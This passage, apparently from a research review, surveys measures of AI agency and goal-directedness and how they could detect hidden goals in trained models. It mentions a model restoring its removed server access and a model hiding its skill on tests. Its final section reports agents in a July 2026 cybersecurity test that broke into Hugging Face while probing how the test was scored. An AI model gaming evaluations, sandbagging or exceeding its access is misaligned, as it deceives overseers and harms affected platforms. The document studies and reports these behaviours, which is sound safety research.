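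The fixed-goal seeker behaves similarly. If it starts in a random cell, the entropy of its position falls from 2.32 bits to 0 within two steps. Its starting cell can be recovered from a log of its moves, so if the system includes the log, the system's entropy stays at 2.32 bits.

However, the script player also reduces entropy. If it starts in a random cell, the entropy of its position falls to 1.37 bits after one cycle, because the right-hand wall causes runs that start in cells 3, 4 and 5 to end in the same cell. Samengo accepts that any fall in entropy lets an observer ascribe a goal, but adds that observers do so only when it gives them economical and accurate predictions. If the demon regularly stopped working, an observer who assumed that the gas wants to shrink would predict badly. Even if Samengo is right that purposes are mental constructs, anyone who adopts the same boundary can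 check whether many starting points lead to the same end, though this would not show that the system contains a purpose.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion without relying on physics. If a goal is whatever helps an observer predict behaviour, several goals may predict it equally well, and a score measures how well the chosen model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. They argue that looking inside the system does not settle which goal it has, because a goal can lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task. This finding suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

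Other agents further complicate the measurement. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for cheese, one of which moves away from it. The second mouse cannot tell whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each has to reason about the other's reasoning. MEG avoids this by treating everything except one agent as a fixed environment. Without that assumption, the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

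These points count strongly against claims such as "this model has the goal of acquiring money", because the evidence may fit many similar goals. They count less against narrower claims about how much better than chance a stated set of utility functions predicts a model's actions in a stated environment. Such claims have a factual answer, even if it is hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as practical tools, as long as researchers make the assumptions explicit. They prefer to study behaviour in realistic simulations, but someone would still have to decide which patterns in a simulation count as persistence.

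Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the most general argument. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a separate choice:

- what to include in the system
- which causal variables to use when tracing the source of an action
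- which goals count as meaningful
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

Together these choices form a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, unless the investigator has a principle that rules out such goals. The fixed-goal seeker adapts if choosing a different move in each cell counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in its rule.

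Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical. They don't formally define a frame or give a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, but also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would make some frames better than others. If the argument is right, one model can be more agentic than another only relative to a frame. Comparisons between models in the same frame would still be valid, as would a comparison of one model before and after training.

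### Why a relative measure can still be useful

A measure of agency can be reproducible if investigators state the boundary, the variables, the timescale and the candidate goals. Similarly, a car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to a passing train, but two people who agree on the reference point will measure the same speed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends MEG on these grounds, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. The paper also concedes that a high score shows only that behaviour closely resembles the pursuit of some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own.

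These scores are harder to convert than speeds. Converting a speed from one reference point to another takes a single subtraction. Krakauer and colleagues' formula does something similar for A*, but it requires records of the variables on both sides of the boundary. Converting empowerment per token into empowerment per tool call would require a new calculation.

Experiments can also show that a frame is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, where each country set its pollution level by vote. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. This reduced the error, compared with assuming no change in pollution, by 95% under a voting system in which people pay for their effect on others and by 89% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error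 rose by 9%. The single-agent description therefore worked for some voting systems but failed for another, which suggests that frames are not all equally good.

Predictions about what happens after an intervention, like this one, do not depend on what anyone calls an agent. The fixed-goal seeker returns to cell 3 from every other cell, whether an observer attributes this to a goal, a reflex or a fall in entropy. A safety tester who finds that a model restores its access to a server each time someone removes it has learned something important, even if philosophers disagree about whether the model wants the access.

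Someone can state the frame and still choose a convenient one. For example, a developer could truthfully report that A* for a model's weights was 0 throughout deployment, but this would be true of any model whose weights stay fixed, whatever it did.

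## Turning a score into a detector for trained models

Fixing the boundary and variables makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show how high a score has to be before anyone should worry. Researchers would have to find that threshold by testing the measure on systems whose goals they already know.

1. Define the property to detect, such as pursuing an outcome that nobody assigned, and choose the boundary, variables and timescale before looking at any results.
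2. Record the model on the same tasks at successive checkpoints, which are copies saved at different moments in training.
3. Compute the score for three baselines: a policy that picks valid actions at random, a policy that replays a recorded run without reading anything, and the model's own records with actions and outcomes shuffled.
4. Intervene, for example by moving the agent away from a state it has settled in or blocking its usual route, and compute the score again.
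5. Choose a threshold using one group of models.
6. Apply the threshold to a second group, in which some models have goals that somebody trained into them, and count the misses and false alarms.

Developers already save and test checkpoints. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) scored nine checkpoints from five training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model on repairing real software. Those scores measure capability, but a developer could score the same checkpoints for other properties. A rise in A* across these stages could be misleading. The third stage introduced records resembling agents at work, so a jump there might look like the appearance of a goal. But that stage also introduced training on texts of 32,000 tokens, which later stages extended to 128,000 and 256,000. A longer context holds more stored text, which can raise A* by itself.

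Each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score. If the random policy scores as high as the model, the score may reflect only noise or what the tools make possible. If the replayed run scores as high, routine is enough to explain the score. The shuffled records, like Riedl's, show how much of the score comes from the small sample size.

The models without a trained-in goal need as much fine-tuning as the others, on rewards that favour no particular outcome. Otherwise the detector may only be picking up fine-tuning, as Xu and Rivera warned about their own classifier. Even with this control, a goal that arises unplanned may look different from one instilled on purpose, so the error rates might not apply to unplanned goals.

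The corridor example shows why a threshold should be tested on controllers that weren't used to set it. After an experimenter moves the agent to a random cell, MEG for the goal of reaching cell 3 is 1.58 bits for the fixed-goal seeker, 0.19 for the varying-goal seeker and 0 for the other two controllers. A threshold of 0.1 bits classifies all four correctly, but it misses a new seeker whose goal is cell 1. That seeker scores exactly 0 because its moves are, on average, as good as random ones at bringing it near cell 3.

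### The nearest attempts

Nobody seems to have carried out this whole procedure with any of the measures. Ingel and colleagues tracked autonomy through training but had no models with and without goals to tell apart. Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with performance. Xu and Rivera's classifier had labels, but these recorded how each model was trained, not what it pursued.

Song and Zhu (2026) made the closest attempt in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, using a score of their own. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on rewards they wrote themselves. In one task, the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and each test carried a fixed reward. After every round, they placed the model at each test 4,096 times and recorded which test it chose next.

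From these choices they assigned each test a height, without using the rewards. If the model favours certain tests wherever it starts, its moves should run downhill more often than uphill. The score, r, is the correlation over all pairs of tests between the difference in height and

log [probability of moving from i to j / probability of moving from j to i].

It rose during training. The final heights correlated at 0.86 with those that theory predicts from the rewards, and at 0.61 in a second task, checking the solution to a physics problem. The method therefore recovered roughly what the model had learned to favour, without a candidate goal as input.

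Song and Zhu also ran a control in which they added rewards for particular moves, such as going from one given test to another, without favouring any destination overall. Mean reward still rose during training at every setting, but the final r fell from 0.78 to 0.46 as the added rewards grew stronger. The difference between preferring a destination and preferring certain moves is much like the difference between a seeker and the script player.

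Setting a threshold would still be hard. A smaller model from another family, Gemma-4-E4B, rose from 0.10 to only 0.51 on the original rewards, barely above the 0.46 that Qwen reached in the control. Some agreement also arises by chance, because eight heights are fitted to only 28 pairs. If the ratios were random, the best-fitting heights would give a correlation of about 0.5. Song and Zhu estimate the heights differently, so their chance level may be lower, but anyone building a detector would need to know it.

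In the corridor, r would not help, because there are no loops and some set of heights therefore always fits the ratios exactly. The script player's pacing, for example, fits a valley with cell 2 at the bottom, as if the player were seeking that cell.

The choice of variables matters here too. When Song and Zhu used the physics task to test the models trained on safety tests, r hardly changed from round to round, so a monitor that used only the physics task would have missed the new preference. They also defined all the states in advance, which is much harder for an agent acting freely on the web.

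Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, did use thresholds, but to detect disturbances. Their measure is the share of information that an agent's state S, action A and next state S′ have in common:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

In one experiment, agents learned to control a simulated running robot. The physics was then altered, or noise was added to the agents' readings or actions. An alarm went off when P or any of three related quantities left its usual range. In 168 trials, this alarm caught 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on reward. It took a median of 42 time windows to detect a disturbance, while the reward alarm took 184.

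These are good results for a fault monitor, but combining four alarms raises the risk of a false alarm. If each went off wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 19% of the time. Hafez and colleagues also left out runs whose readings were unstable before the disturbance, which a developer could not do with an unstable model. More importantly, the alarm compares an agent with its own earlier behaviour, so it could detect a change but not a goal that the agent had from the start.

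Their separate definition of agency is no better at detecting goals. It requires that the state not fully determine the action, that the action affect what follows, and that predicting forwards in time be harder or easier than predicting backwards. The random walker and the script player meet all three conditions. The two seekers fail the first once they have reached their goals.

### How much information the records can guarantee

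A developer might want a guarantee that a score is at least some value. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such guarantees are weak unless one assumes something about where the data come from. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and returns a number B, with 99% confidence that the true mutual information is at least B, whatever the source. Then, with a probability of at least 96%,

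B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

This comes to 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, for the same reason as in the birthday problem. If an investigator has N texts and no two are alike, they may come from an endless variety or from a fixed stock many times larger than N², since N draws from such a stock rarely include a repeat. The entropy of that stock is about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so no bound that has to hold in both cases can be higher. McAllester and Stratos point out that this contradicts a published guarantee for the neural estimator MINE, and they found an error in the guarantee's proof.

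The mutual information in text can easily exceed the limit. If an agent always exactly repeated 20-token commands whose tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the mutual information between command and repetition would be 332 bits, but guaranteeing that value would take about 10⁴⁹ independent runs. Because each token depends on those before it, a run of a million tokens is much closer to one independent sample than to a million.

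The limit does not rule out guarantees for small quantities, such as EELMA's scores of less than 1 bit. Nor does it apply if the investigator reduces the records to a few categories. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a number of samples that is always sufficient when the variables take a and b possible values:

n = (2/ε²) ln [(2^(ab) − 2)/α].

Here 1 − α is the confidence, and ε gets smaller as the acceptable error does. With the corridor's three actions and five cells, about 22,000 independent records are enough to estimate the mutual information to within half a bit at 95% confidence, and about 900,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 bits. With 50 kinds of tool call and 50 kinds of outcome, estimating it to within 0.1 bits takes about 250 million. The formula allows for the worst case, and the paper also gives a tighter version that depends on the data.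 But sorting text into a few kinds discards information that may reveal a goal.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies. A model predicts Y first without X and then with it, and the improvement is the estimate. Goodall and colleagues' semantic transfer entropy takes a similar approach. The method can give sensible estimates of large entropies from samples of a practical size, but the difference may be too high or too low because each prediction has its own error.

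A detector can work without the guarantee if its scores separate the two groups of models and its error rates are known where the scores overlap. The number of test models then matters more than the number of tokens.

### Rare properties and false alarms

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have the property, and that a test flags 90% of them but also 10% of the rest. Of the 116 models it flags, only 18 have the property and the other 98 are false alarms. It also misses two models that have the property. The table compares this test with some alternatives.

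| Models with the property, and test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000; catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 of 1,000; catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 20 of 1,000; two independent 90%/10% tests must agree | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 500 of 1,000; catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The first and last rows describe the same test. A laboratory that tried it on equal numbers of models with and without the property would find nine in ten alarms correct, but that share could be much lower in use, where the property may be rarer.

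Requiring two tests to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. Two information measures that both react to varied behaviour would tend to flag the same harmless models. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would help as much, but to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 harmless models without a single false alarm. Three hundred fine-tuned copies of one model would provide little evidence, because they might all share whatever keeps the score low.

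Testing at many checkpoints also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm at each of nine checkpoints, its chance of at least one is 61%. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the developer would have to measure it over whole series of checkpoints.

A test can still be worth running even if five out of six models it flags lack the property. It narrows 1,000 models down to 116 and raises the chance that any one of them has the property from 2% to 16%. That is a reason to examine a flagged model more closely, but not to claim that it has a goal of its own.

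### Why agreement with reward is not detection

Researchers often support a measure by showing that it correlates with task reward, as EELMA's score does on some benchmarks. This is evidence that the measure tracks success. But suppose one model simply follows its instructions, while another follows them because they happen to suit a hidden goal. If both earn the same reward, a score that matched reward perfectly would be the same for both, so it could not detect the hidden goal.

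A capability score can appear to detect goals if skilled models are more likely to have them. If 40 of 50 skilled models have a trained-in goal and 10 of 50 unskilled models do, a test that flags every skilled model catches 80% of the models with goals and wrongly flags 20% of the others. But the test can't distinguish models with goals from models without them when all are equally skilled. To reveal this problem, researchers would have to vary skill and goals independently and check that the score changes with the goal when skill stays the same.

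### Direct tests of language models

Everitt and colleagues handle the problem by measuring skill separately. Besides the two-block tower, they asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the models also had to build the towers, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted the task. A fourth task combined building with noisy measurements. Eight models did 30 runs of each task with three, four and five blocks. To estimate how a model would perform if it used its full skill, they simulated 10,000 attempts using the errors it made on each part alone.

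Some models did not fully use the skill they had. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at carrying out a building plan when that was the whole task, but they did no better than other models when it was part of a larger task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they still fell well short of what its skill allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

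The method assumes that models try hard on the small tests. If the model in the earlier example, which scored 0.5, had been just as careless on those tests, the experimenters would have estimated its full-skill result to be no higher than its actual one and given it a score of 1. A model that deliberately hid its skill would also get an inflated score. Everitt and colleagues add that models may have been trained to give short answers, which would conflict with measuring a block many times.

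Arghal and colleagues kept the difficulty constant instead. They ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 grids, then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well it moved, so its success did not depend on a habit such as favouring one direction. Changing the grids in this way is a simple way to rule out some routines.

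They also looked inside the model using probes, which are small networks trained to read information from another network's activity. The better of two probes correctly identified what a square contained about 70% of the time, and placed both the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. They then checked whether the agent's wrong moves made sense on the map the probe had decoded, and on average 58% did. This suggests that in those cases the model had a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of purpose, a distinction that none of the information measures makes. The 58% needs to be compared with a baseline, though, because any given move in an open grid brings the agent closer to almost half of all possible goal squares, so many wrong moves would also make sense on a scrambled map.

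Another decoder was used to look for the model's plans in its activity. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases from activity before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model held some information about its route before it had written anything.

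It is less clear whether the model acted on the activity that the probes read. Overwriting a single layer at those positions did not change its moves. The moves changed only when the experimenters overwrote all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. In a much smaller network, Ye found that the network's actions measurably affected its input, but its internal state carried almost no information about whether it was acting. A probe could therefore find information that does not drive behaviour, or miss an influence that can be measured from outside the network.

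Unlike the information measures, Everitt and colleagues' method can distinguish a model that won't do a task from one that can't, and Arghal and colleagues' method can distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal. But both studies started with a goal that the researchers had written into the prompt. Effective empowerment and transfer entropy don't require such a goal or a task divided into parts, so researchers could use them to decide where to test, for example by finding the moments when an agent's actions most affect what follows. They could then test directly for a particular goal at those moments.

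### A case from July 2026

One real investigation into agents' motives used none of these measures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test strayed from their assigned tasks and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. Many had written that their tasks were impossible, and they kept investigating the scoring after they had found another way to produce the expected answers. However, AI agents did much of the reading for METR and made mistakes, about 7% of the transcripts contained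 some falsified entries, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. Investigators could use such records to estimate transfer entropy between agents, or the effective empowerment of their actions. These estimates might show which agents led the others, but not what the agents wanted, and agents that read one another's messages are not independent samples. MEG could compare the two suspected goals, but only with a model of what other actions would have led to. Measuring information flow would require new experiments, which METR wants investigators to be able to run. According to the news site The Decoder, METR asks for access to all the models involved, so that investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and says that removing parts of the training data to see what changes would also help.
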